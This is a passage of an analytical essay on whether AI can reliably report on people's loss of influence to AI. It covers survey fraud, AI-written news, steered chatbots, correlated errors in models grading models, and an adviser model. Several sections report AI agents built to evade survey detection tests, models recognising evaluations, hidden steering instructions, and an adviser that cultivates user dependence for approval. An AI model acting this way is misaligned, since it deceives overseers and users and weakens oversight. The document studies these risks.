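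Chatbots can also be better than what they replace. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote 30 questions around false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the results. Six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the relevant links on the first page of search results offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. (An AI system drafted Abu-Fadel's article and human editors revised it, so this account of AI's accuracy has itself passed through AI.)

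Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others on false stories with little credible coverage. AI models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. The models seem to do best on stories that people have already checked. They would have the least information to draw on for subjects like a slow change in how ministries work, which few reporters cover and no fact-checker has examined.

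### Newspapers that AI helped to write

People who avoid chatbots may still be reading AI-written text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used an AI detector called Pangram to check 186,507 articles published by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. Their highest estimate is that it wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written articles, which would account for fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles it flagged.

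Large newspapers used AI less, with the detector flagging 1.7% of articles in those with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% in the rest. Weather reports were much more likely to be AI-written than articles about war or crime. Rates also varied by owner, from above 15% at two newspaper groups to below 1% at two others. Readers could seldom tell, since only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed any use of AI.

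The researchers then checked 100 articles labelled as AI-written and 100 labelled as human-written. They found at least one made-up or mistaken claim, such as an invented quotation, in 41 of the AI-written articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Part of this gap may come from the kind of newspaper that uses AI, since a newspaper short of reporters is probably short of editors too. But those newspapers matter most for noticing changes in local government, because a national newspaper is unlikely to send anyone to a small-town council meeting.

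The share of opinion articles flagged for AI use also rose quickly at the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests accounted for much of this, while the regular columnists hardly used AI. So a senator may publish an article that AI partly wrote, and a voter may read an AI summary of it.

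### Opinion surveys

Polls could measure whether people feel they have lost influence, but only if people are answering them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It could also shift a poll's result when instructed to, or guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly. The study shows that AI can take surveys convincingly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

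Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common AI responses are in online surveys. They put 12 tests for AI into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to 893 respondents on seven online platforms. Five of the tests caught AI without catching many people. Only 2.4% of the people surveyed in person failed at least one of those five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Failure rates on the other five platforms were between 9% and 20%.

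The failure rates include some false alarms. If the tests catch every AI respondent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, a failure rate $f$ implies an AI share of

$$p = \frac{f - 0.024}{1 - 0.024},$$

which gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. The true shares could be lower, because people who take surveys at home may look up answers or paste text and fail the tests for that reason.

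The suspect answers changed a result. When asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. With the flagged answers included, the average on Mechanical Turk was well above the average among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed those answers, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

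One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. Zhang and colleagues find its cost somewhat reassuring, because it spent $6.23 per survey to earn $1. That loss should deter someone who takes surveys for the money, but not a government or company that wants to change the result. Adding 100 false answers to 900 real ones would cost $623 and could move a result from 50% to 45%. The government or company would still need 100 accounts that passed as human, and the better platforms check identities.

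Some researchers think the alarm is premature. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger and confused separate risks, though one of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers an analysis that found chatbots were not yet infiltrating online surveys. Two of its authors also work for Prolific, but an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous. These conclusions are compatible with the low rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific.

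Real people can also use AI to answer surveys for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but tests for fully automated respondents could miss those who were using AI. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared AI-written answers with people's answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI's answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups, so they could hide real disagreement.

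Contamination of this kind could conceal a trend. Suppose a fraction $q$ of answers comes from AI, that a share $h$ of people feel they have lost influence, and that a share $m$ of the AI answers claim the same. The poll will report

$$(1-q)h + qm.$$

If $h$ rises from 40% to 52% while $q$ rises from 5% to 30%, and $m$ stays at 10%, the reported share goes from 38.5% to 39.4%. A 12-point shift in opinion would appear as a shift of less than one point. These figures are invented, and AI answers could just as easily exaggerate a trend. Polls by Pew and AP-NORC are less exposed than most because they recruit people from randomly chosen addresses and don't let volunteers sign up, but their panel members can still ask a chatbot how to answer.

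### Consultations and official statistics

Before changing a rule, a British ministry will often publish its plans and invite replies, which officials sort into themes. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult to do the sorting. Consult proposes themes, officials review them, and the tool then sorts the replies into them. It was first used live in 2025, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials also read every reply, and the government reported that the differences between their sorting and the tool's had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. The team later used Consult to sort more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry, which took about two hours.

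The ranking of themes is a good test of whether the tool finds what many people wrote, but a poor test of whether it finds the one reply from a retired inspector who noticed something nobody else did. An official might overlook that reply too. But if officials stop reading every reply once the tool has proved reliable, they will learn what the public thinks only from its list of themes. Working without AI may be no better, since a team faced with 50,000 replies might read only a sample.

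Statisticians have used simpler forms of AI for longer. In 2014 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began using machine learning to turn written descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes, and by 2019 software was assigning more than 85% of the codes. The bureau found the software more accurate, on average, than trained people. AI clearly improves the data here, at least for injuries that fit the existing codes.

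New kinds of work may not fit the existing occupation codes. A clerk who once wrote letters and now approves AI's letters may keep the same job title and the same code, and the statistics will show no change. Human coders with the same list would make the same choice, but after reading hundreds of such job descriptions, they may realise that the category no longer makes sense and ask for a new one. A classifier will keep choosing the nearest code unless somebody designs it to flag odd cases.

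### Research, including research on AI

Scientists use AI to write papers, and it shows in their vocabulary. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words whose use had suddenly risen above earlier trends. During the Covid-19 pandemic these were mostly nouns connected with the disease, but in 2024 they were mostly verbs and adjectives that chatbots were known to use often, such as "delves" and "showcasing". The researchers estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

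This is the clearest documented case of shared habits of phrasing. The word "delves" is harmless by itself, and AI help may be useful to a scientist writing in her third language. Shared habits of emphasis matter more. As a hypothetical example, if the most popular models tended to describe automation as "streamlining", thousands of reports by different people could make the same change sound equally benign, and readers might mistake this for independent agreement. Emphasis is also much harder to count than words.

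AI also leaves things out when it condenses research. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Many of the summaries dropped the details that limited a finding, turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries written by people to contain such broad generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate didn't help. A hospital that relied on a similar summary of the Norwegian colonoscopy trial might conclude that AI doesn't erode doctors' skills, without learning that the trial followed 13 doctors. Chatbots can have the same fault when they answer questions about the news. Jordaan (2026) writes in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that they may get the facts right and still fail on context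 and judgement.

Research on AI also relies on AI. The company behind Pangram examined about 75,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. AI companies also use their own models to help evaluate those models, as Sharma and colleagues did when they had Claude rate conversations with Claude. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests.

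### Steering by owners and governments

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

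Users discovered both changes quickly, which supports the view that people would notice, but both changes were crude. A chatbot that talks about South Africa when asked about baseball is bound to attract attention, and users found the instruction to leave out some sources only because Grok would reveal it. A similar instruction could have lasted much longer in a system that kept its instructions secret.

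Governments can steer AI by law. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A popular chatbot released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. People outside China could spot the omission because they had other accounts of what happened, but someone who had grown up with only that chatbot and similar sources would have had nothing to compare it with.

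A company may also influence what people see by deciding which searches AI answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, overviews appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics and 26.6% of those about health. Google says it is cautious about sensitive topics, which may well be sensible. But it doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can learn about them only by running tens of thousands of searches. The difference in rates is evidence that Google chooses when AI answers, but not that it favours any party.

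### Writing assistants that change the writer's mind

AI writing assistants can influence people's opinions as they write, whereas pollsters and officials assume that people report opinions they already have. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, that the researchers had set to suggest text favouring one side. These people were more likely to argue that side in their posts and to hold that view in a survey afterwards. Most of them hadn't noticed the bias.

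In more recent experiments with over 2,500 participants, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Xu and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries changed people's attitudes and their support for policies.

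The researchers deliberately biased these assistants and measured opinions soon afterwards, so the experiments don't show that ordinary assistants have lasting effects. But they reveal a kind of error that better polling can't remove. If someone uses an assistant to reply to a government consultation on AI in public services, and its suggestions make her more favourable to the idea, her reply will partly reflect those suggestions, even though it is sincere and the ministry may count it correctly.

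### Whether human channels were any better

Newspaper owners have always steered the news. In a 26-country survey reported by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 70% of people said media owners had undue influence on the news, and 70% said the same of politicians. Survey fraud also predates chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in which people share tips on getting into paid surveys and buy other people's worker IDs. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries with poor English.

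AI can also give people evidence they would never have reached. A third of those who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they use them to translate it into their own language, and 30% use them to make it easier to understand. Few people would read even one of a ministry's annual reports, but a citizen who wants to know how much of the ministry's work AI now does could ask a chatbot to go through ten years of them in an afternoon.

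So AI has to be compared with real editors, pollsters and officials, and its channels differ from theirs in scale, uniformity and ownership.

A change to Google's model can alter the answers that 2 billion people see, far more than an editor's mistake at one newspaper can reach. Television networks also had large audiences in the 1970s, when three of them supplied most of the television news that Americans watched. But everyone watching a network saw the same broadcast and could argue about it the next day. Chatbots write a separate answer for each user, so a consistent slant may escape notice unless somebody collects many answers.

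The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that AI overviews drew on a wider range of sources than the ordinary search results beneath them. The five most-cited websites accounted for 20% of the overviews' citations, whereas the top five websites in the search results accounted for 47% of the links. The sites cited in the overviews were also more credible on average than the full page of results, though less credible than the first three links. But one company's model wrote all the overviews, so a tendency in that model could affect what it took from every source. If different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, switching between them will offer little protection.

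The comparison goes most clearly against AI on ownership. A newspaper owner with shares in a railway could keep bad news about railways out of one paper, but a rival could print it. The largest AI companies sell the systems to which people may be handing over their influence, and they also supply a growing share of the tools people would use to notice this. Their rivals would gladly expose a competitor's bias, but all of these companies would gain if the public were relaxed about using more AI. None of the evidence shows that they have slanted their systems for this purpose.

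The same companies also affect whether anyone can pay for original reporting. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. At least half of the pages that overviews cited carried advertising that earns money only if people visit, while Google's own advertisements still appeared beside the overviews. People who choose to use a chatbot for news may click through more often. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 9% of respondents in those countries used chatbots for news, but 4% of all respondents, or nearly half of those users, said they often or always clicked through to the original source. However, people tend to overstate such habits, and most people who see an overview did not choose to consult AI.

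Errors in AI summaries can also damage the original source's reputation. In separate BBC research that EBU and BBC cite, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes. A local paper could report accurately on a council's use of AI, lose its readers to a summary, and then be blamed for the summary's mistakes. If the paper closes, the AI systems that relied on its reporting will have less information for answering questions about who makes the council's decisions.

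## Whether AI can be used to check on AI

Someone who doubts an AI summary of the news can ask another AI system to check it. A government that feared losing influence to AI could similarly have AI read every ministry's files each year and report whether people still made the decisions. This would cost little, and no committee could read as much. But the government would need a reason from outside the report to believe it.

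### A fuel gauge and its own readings

Epistemic circularity means relying on a source of information to establish that the same source is reliable. The American philosopher William Alston first used the term in this sense, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*.

In 2000 another philosopher, Jonathan Vogel, described a driver called Roxanne who trusts her fuel gauge completely but has never checked it. She sees that it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right this time. If she does this every day for a month, she can list 30 apparently correct readings and conclude that her gauge is reliable.

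Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It can't be a good way to test a gauge, because a gauge stuck at "full" would get the same perfect record. But the faulty step is hard to find. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge happens to work, then under reliabilism she can know the tank is full, and the rest follows by simple inference. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is more general, because any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable also seems to let them establish its reliability far too easily.

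Roxanne can test her fuel gauge by pouring a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank and watching the needle. An official who asks a chatbot every month whether people still run his ministry, and believes it every time, is also bootstrapping. He would probably see the mistake if someone described it to him, but he might miss it if he checked the chatbot's answers against a summary of the ministry's files that a similar system had written.

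Influence is also harder to monitor than fuel. A fuel gauge usually stays accurate as the tank empties, but an AI system used to monitor people's influence may become less reliable as that influence declines. People who have lost influence over AI companies and public records are less able to test the system, correct it or insist on honest answers.

### When silence is evidence

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a serious loss of influence is under way. She consults a source that reports "no loss" 90% of the time when there is none, and 20% of the time when there is one. Let $L$ stand for a serious loss and $N$ for a report of "no loss". By Bayes' theorem,

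$$P(L \mid N) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.69} \approx 0.09.$$

The report lowers the chance from 30% to about 9%, so she has good reason to feel reassured. A warning from the same source would have raised it to about 77%.

If the source reports "no loss" 90% of the time whether or not there is one, the calculation becomes

$$P(L \mid N) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = 0.3,$$

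and she has learned nothing, although she has read exactly the same words. The absence of a warning is evidence of safety only if the source would probably have given a warning had there been a loss. A good overall record doesn't guarantee this. With these numbers, a source that reported "no loss" every single time would be right 70% of the time.

If a source gets worse at detecting a loss as the loss advances, its report of "no loss" can make an advanced loss more likely. Suppose the 30% consists of a 20% chance of an early loss, which the source would usually report, and a 10% chance of an advanced loss. If the source would report "no loss" 90% of the time both when the loss is advanced and when there is none, that report lowers the probability of an early loss and raises the probability of an advanced one above 10%.

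| State of affairs | Chance before the report | Chance that the source reports "no loss" | Chance after a report of "no loss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious loss | 70% | 90% | 83% |
| Early loss | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Advanced loss | 10% | 90% | 12% |

The report lowers the estimated overall chance of a loss from 30% to 17%, so it is still somewhat reassuring. But it almost rules out the early loss, which people could perhaps reverse, and slightly raises the chance of the advanced loss.

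These figures are all invented, and a real user would need to get real ones from somewhere other than the source itself. Researchers could build the archive of a fictional ministry in which AI gradually takes over the drafting, then count how often a system reports the change. But models can often recognise tests, so a good score would leave some doubt about how the same system would report on a real ministry.

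### Why ten AI systems are not ten witnesses

A cautious government might ask ten AI systems from different companies and act on what most of them report. How much this helps depends on whether the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose $n$ sources each estimate the same quantity, the variance of each source's error is $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The error of their average then has variance

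$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ fully independent sources would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten sources with $r = 0.6$ therefore count as $10/6.4$, or about 1.6. A hundred would count as about 1.66, and no number of them could count as more than $1/r$, or about 1.67.

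Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Pairs of models from the same company shared more of their mistakes than other pairs. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, underlying design.

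Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong when it would have answered incorrectly itself. A government that used this year's system to check next year's could therefore underrate the newer system.

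They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' preferences had been random and unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure error alone. Still, if 20 newsrooms used AI to sort their tips, they could all pass over a retired official's story about her old ministry.

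Measuring similarity takes some care, because good systems agree a lot merely by being right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

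If the two models actually agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be $0.09/0.18$, or 0.5. The researchers' own version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

The same team had nine models grade 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues also found that strong models learned more from a weaker model's annotations when the two made different mistakes.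 However, the most capable models, which people would presumably want as checkers, make the most similar mistakes.

The models in those two studies are now old. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat newer ones from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for equally accurate independent judges.

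Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from rival firms. When Kohli told the models to reason step by step, their errors became slightly more correlated. The majority verdict was better than the best single model's on only one test, by 0.2 percentage points.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would count as four to six independent judges on the same tasks. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority human answer was treated as correct, even when most people were wrong. But the models did no better on a separate set of questions with fixed answers, where the nine models counted as 1.99 independent judges.

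*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for more powerful systems. It includes 83 cases in which Jev, a specialised decision model, was confidently wrong according to the reference answers and three large language models also gave verdicts. The middle verdict of the three matched Jev's answer in 82 of those cases. Combining the models' verdicts never clearly beat the best single judge. The models may have been right in some of the disputed cases, since reference answers can also be mistaken, but somebody has to examine those cases to find out, and another AI system's verdict would add very little.

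### A shared taste for AI-written text

AI systems may also favour AI-written material when they choose what people should see. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item they had a description by a person and one by a language model, and they asked five models to recommend one of the two. They also asked people, who didn't know which was which. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4, a leading model of 2023:

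| Items described | AI systems choosing the AI-written version | People choosing the AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with people matters because AI may write better descriptions. For papers and films, people mostly preferred GPT-4's versions too, so quality could explain a good part of the models' choices, but it can't easily explain the result for products. With descriptions by the weaker GPT-3.5, the gap for films disappeared. The human comparison comes from only 13 research assistants, and all the models are now obsolete. Kulveit, a co-author of the study, also has a position to defend on where such a bias might lead.

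The study did not test whether the pattern extends from advertisements to reports. If it does, it could affect which reports reach a minister. For example, an inspector might write a blunt account of how a department stopped making its own decisions, and an AI system that sorts the minister's reading might rank it below a smoother AI-written report on the same department.

A government probably couldn't cancel out this bias by having one company's model sort another company's text. That would work if each model mainly preferred its own writing, but Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found no sign of this. Across the three kinds of item, models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given each text's appeal to all the models and each model's general preference for AI text. That difference could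 be due to chance, whereas a preference of five points would very probably have been detected. For products, each of the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. The later studies he reviews had differing results. One found that 8 of 20 judging models favoured their own answers, while 9 marked them down. Others found that models favoured models from the same family by between 3 and 12 points. Using a rival company's model as the judge may therefore remove part of the bias, but it can't remove preferences that both models share.

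It is less clear whether different models also produce the same ideas. In a widely noticed 2025 paper, Liwei Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the evidence doesn't establish this. Jiang's team treated two answers as converging if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8, merely because both answers responded to the same request. Pairs in the original data still did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

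When the researchers asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but the rest used many other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. The researchers also got more varied answers by changing the request. Someone using AI to look for signs of lost influence could likewise ask for five competing explanations of the same records. This would give her a wider range of ideas, but she would still need another way to find out which were true.

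### An adviser that can only talk

Even a perfectly accurate adviser can affect how much people rely on it. Some AI safety researchers have long held that a system is safe if it can only answer questions, because people are free to ignore the answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when that freedom protects people.

The model follows one person and one adviser over many rounds. In each round the person acts on the advice with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance on the adviser, $\varepsilon_t$, changes from round to round:

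$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is how much a message builds dependence, for instance through flattery, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks for driving directions, finds they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later he follows them turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone.

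The model also assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done by herself, which is realistic for a chatbot. It leaves out that she might use the advice to form a better plan of her own, for example by guessing from an odd turn in the recommended route that there is traffic ahead. Because it models only compliance, people who argue with their chatbots may do better than it predicts.

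Oberman measures the person's loss against what she could have achieved at the start without the adviser, judged by the goals she had then. A comparison with last month would hardly show a slow loss, because the baseline would fall along with her. The measure uses her original goals because an adviser could otherwise make a loss look like a gain by changing what she wanted. In this version of the model, however, her goals stay fixed, and Oberman leaves drifting goals to later work. Applying the measure to real people would also require some way to tell manipulation from an honest change of mind. The measure can also show a gain if the adviser helps her.

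Suppose the person keeps a fallback, meaning a plan that takes no account of the adviser's messages, and follows it in every round in which she doesn't defer. Each round is worth between 0 and 1 to her, and she values each later round at $\gamma$ times the one before. If her best plan alone is worth $V$ and the amount she can still guarantee herself is $W$, then however hostile the adviser is,

$$V - W \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

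The most she could obtain is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, roughly a ten-round horizon, that maximum is 10. If she defers 5% of the time, the bound on her loss is 5, half the maximum. If she defers 10% of the time or more, the bound is at least the maximum, so it guarantees her nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound reaches the maximum when she defers just 1% of the time. These are worst cases, and an ordinary adviser would do far less damage, but a fallback gives a firm guarantee only to someone who seldom follows advice or doesn't rely on it for long.

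An adviser can build up reliance without hostile aims. Oberman considers one that the developer rewards for the user's approval, and assumes that people who rely on an adviser more also rate it more highly. A message that builds dependence lowers approval a little now but raises it in every later round. In his numerical example, the adviser gains from sending such messages if its memory of the user lasts 16 rounds, but not if it lasts 15. If nobody resets the relationship, his formula implies that the adviser does best by building dependence for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice, and then simply answering the user's questions.

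A safety check at launch would miss this rise in reliance. If the rule is that no single message may shift the person's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance, every message passes even as that level rises, because no message in the model can exceed it. A limit on reliance that the conversation can't change does limit further loss, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to cultivate her reliance. Neither measure undoes harm that has already happened or prevents her own skills from fading with disuse, an effect the model doesn't include.

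A government that asks AI whether it relies too much on AI is relying on AI advice for that question too. If the reports are usually right, officials will check fewer of them, and their ability to judge the matter without AI, the fallback that protects them, will have less and less effect on what the government does. Somebody would also have to set and enforce the limit on reliance. Oberman points out that those people would be users themselves, so his guarantee covers a single relationship and may not hold for a whole society.

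### The case for AI as a warning system

AI has advantages over people in noticing gradual change. People's sense of normal shifts within years, and newcomers never saw the earlier state, but a stored AI model stays the same. Someone could keep a copy of a 2026 model and ask it the same questions in 2046, when most of the officials it learned about had retired. The copy wouldn't deteriorate as human influence declined. AI can also read every draft, log and set of minutes that a government has kept, and might find a pattern that no person would have time to look for.

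*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptic's rough notes, makes the political version of this case. It argues that if developers solve alignment, presidents and the heads of AI companies will have truthful assistants, far more capable than any human adviser, that can warn them that their present course will end in catastrophe. These leaders would have good reason to want such advice, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. A gradual problem would also leave time to study it and respond, with AI doing much of the work. The author therefore finds it hard to see how all people could lose power unless AI were misaligned, though he thinks a small elite might well keep power while most people lost it. In that case, a warning that reached only the leaders might not help anyone else.

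An official can check an AI system's warning without trusting the system blindly. A system that reports a loss can cite the old drafts, the new drafts and the dates. Even if it took AI to find them among a million files, the official can check them in an afternoon, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever discovered it. So for warnings, the circularity of using AI to check on AI is often manageable.

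An AI's report that nothing has changed is harder to check than a warning, because it can't cite evidence the AI missed. People would have to reread all the files to check it properly. They can therefore use AI quite safely to search for signs of trouble, as long as they don't treat an empty result as proof of safety.

Kulveit responds to the hope that future AI will solve the problem by arguing that earlier AI will already have changed the institutions that build it. By then, AI may have helped write a company's training material, grade its models and advise its managers on which kinds of honesty customers will pay for. A system built this way might be truthful about chemistry but much less reliable about whether the company's customers were losing influence.

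The reply is strongest against people who want to wait for better systems before looking into the matter. It is weaker against using systems that exist now, or a stored copy of one, since later changes to a company can't alter the stored copy. But even a stored copy would have to rely on later records, many of them written by newer AI. Kulveit's argument also assumes that the earlier changes made AI less honest on this subject. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how they could do the opposite, with fairly honest systems helping to build more honest ones, which then do the same. Nobody knows which is more likely, but the honesty of the early systems matters a great deal either way. And if AI's influence on institutions is a reason to distrust whatever they produce, it is also a reason to distrust the work of their human inspectors and statisticians.

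The same notes contain a better argument for Kulveit's side than his own, because it requires no failure at the AI companies. The author imagines a world in which many people would rather not hear that humanity is losing its influence, and most of them choose AI systems that play down the danger. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but everyone else denies that these are more truthful, takes their warnings as a personal attack and ignores careful studies showing that they are. The popular systems are excellent on anything people can verify and misleading only about the future.

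This is speculation, but part of it has some support. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with potential for disempowerment more favourably than conversations in general, so customers don't reliably punish an AI system that misleads them. A track record is also a limited basis for trust. If a system has answered 10,000 checkable questions correctly, that is real evidence that it will answer the next one correctly, but much weaker evidence about a question that nobody can check, particularly if the company trained the system on questions with known answers.

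One can still ask why AI should have to meet a standard that nothing else meets. Alston argued that people can't show their most basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, to be reliable without using those same sources. Someone who tests her eyesight has to look at the chart. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston called his results "mostly, by my lights, on the optimistic side". According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), he held that a circular argument can justify a belief, but continued to think that beliefs about basic sources lacked some further desirable status that no such argument could give them.

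If people may trust their eyes on these terms, a check on AI can't be rejected just because it is partly circular. But AI is currently much more like Roxanne's gauge than her eyesight. She has no substitute for perception as a whole, but she can check the gauge against a measured can of fuel. Officials can likewise check an AI report against a paper file or a colleague's memory, and it is careless not to when such checks are available.

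People also tend to discover mistakes of perception without looking for them, as when someone misjudges a doorway and walks into the frame. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe human judgement as part of a loop in which the world and other people give continual feedback on errors. A false report that people still run a ministry might produce no such feedback for years if the ministry kept working well. If the officials who could check the report retired and nobody kept the paper files, AI would become a basic source about human influence in something like Alston's sense. People would then have to trust it as they trust their eyes, but they would be far less likely to find out when it was wrong.

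## Archives, statistics and fixed measures of human influence

A ministry's old files can settle an argument about how it used to make decisions, as long as somebody kept them and nobody has altered them since. Other sources look just as solid but depend on AI somewhere along the way. Three tests help to tell which sources offer an independent vantage point:

1. Someone fixed the source before the change began, or people still produce it without AI.
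2. Its errors have a different cause from the loss of influence and from the AI systems that report on it.
3. People can still read it unaided.

A minister's diary from 2015 passes all three tests even if vanity biased his account, because that bias has nothing to do with AI. But a source can pass and still be useless for measuring human influence. Rainfall records are old, independent and easy to read, and they contain no information about who writes the law.

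### Text from before generative AI

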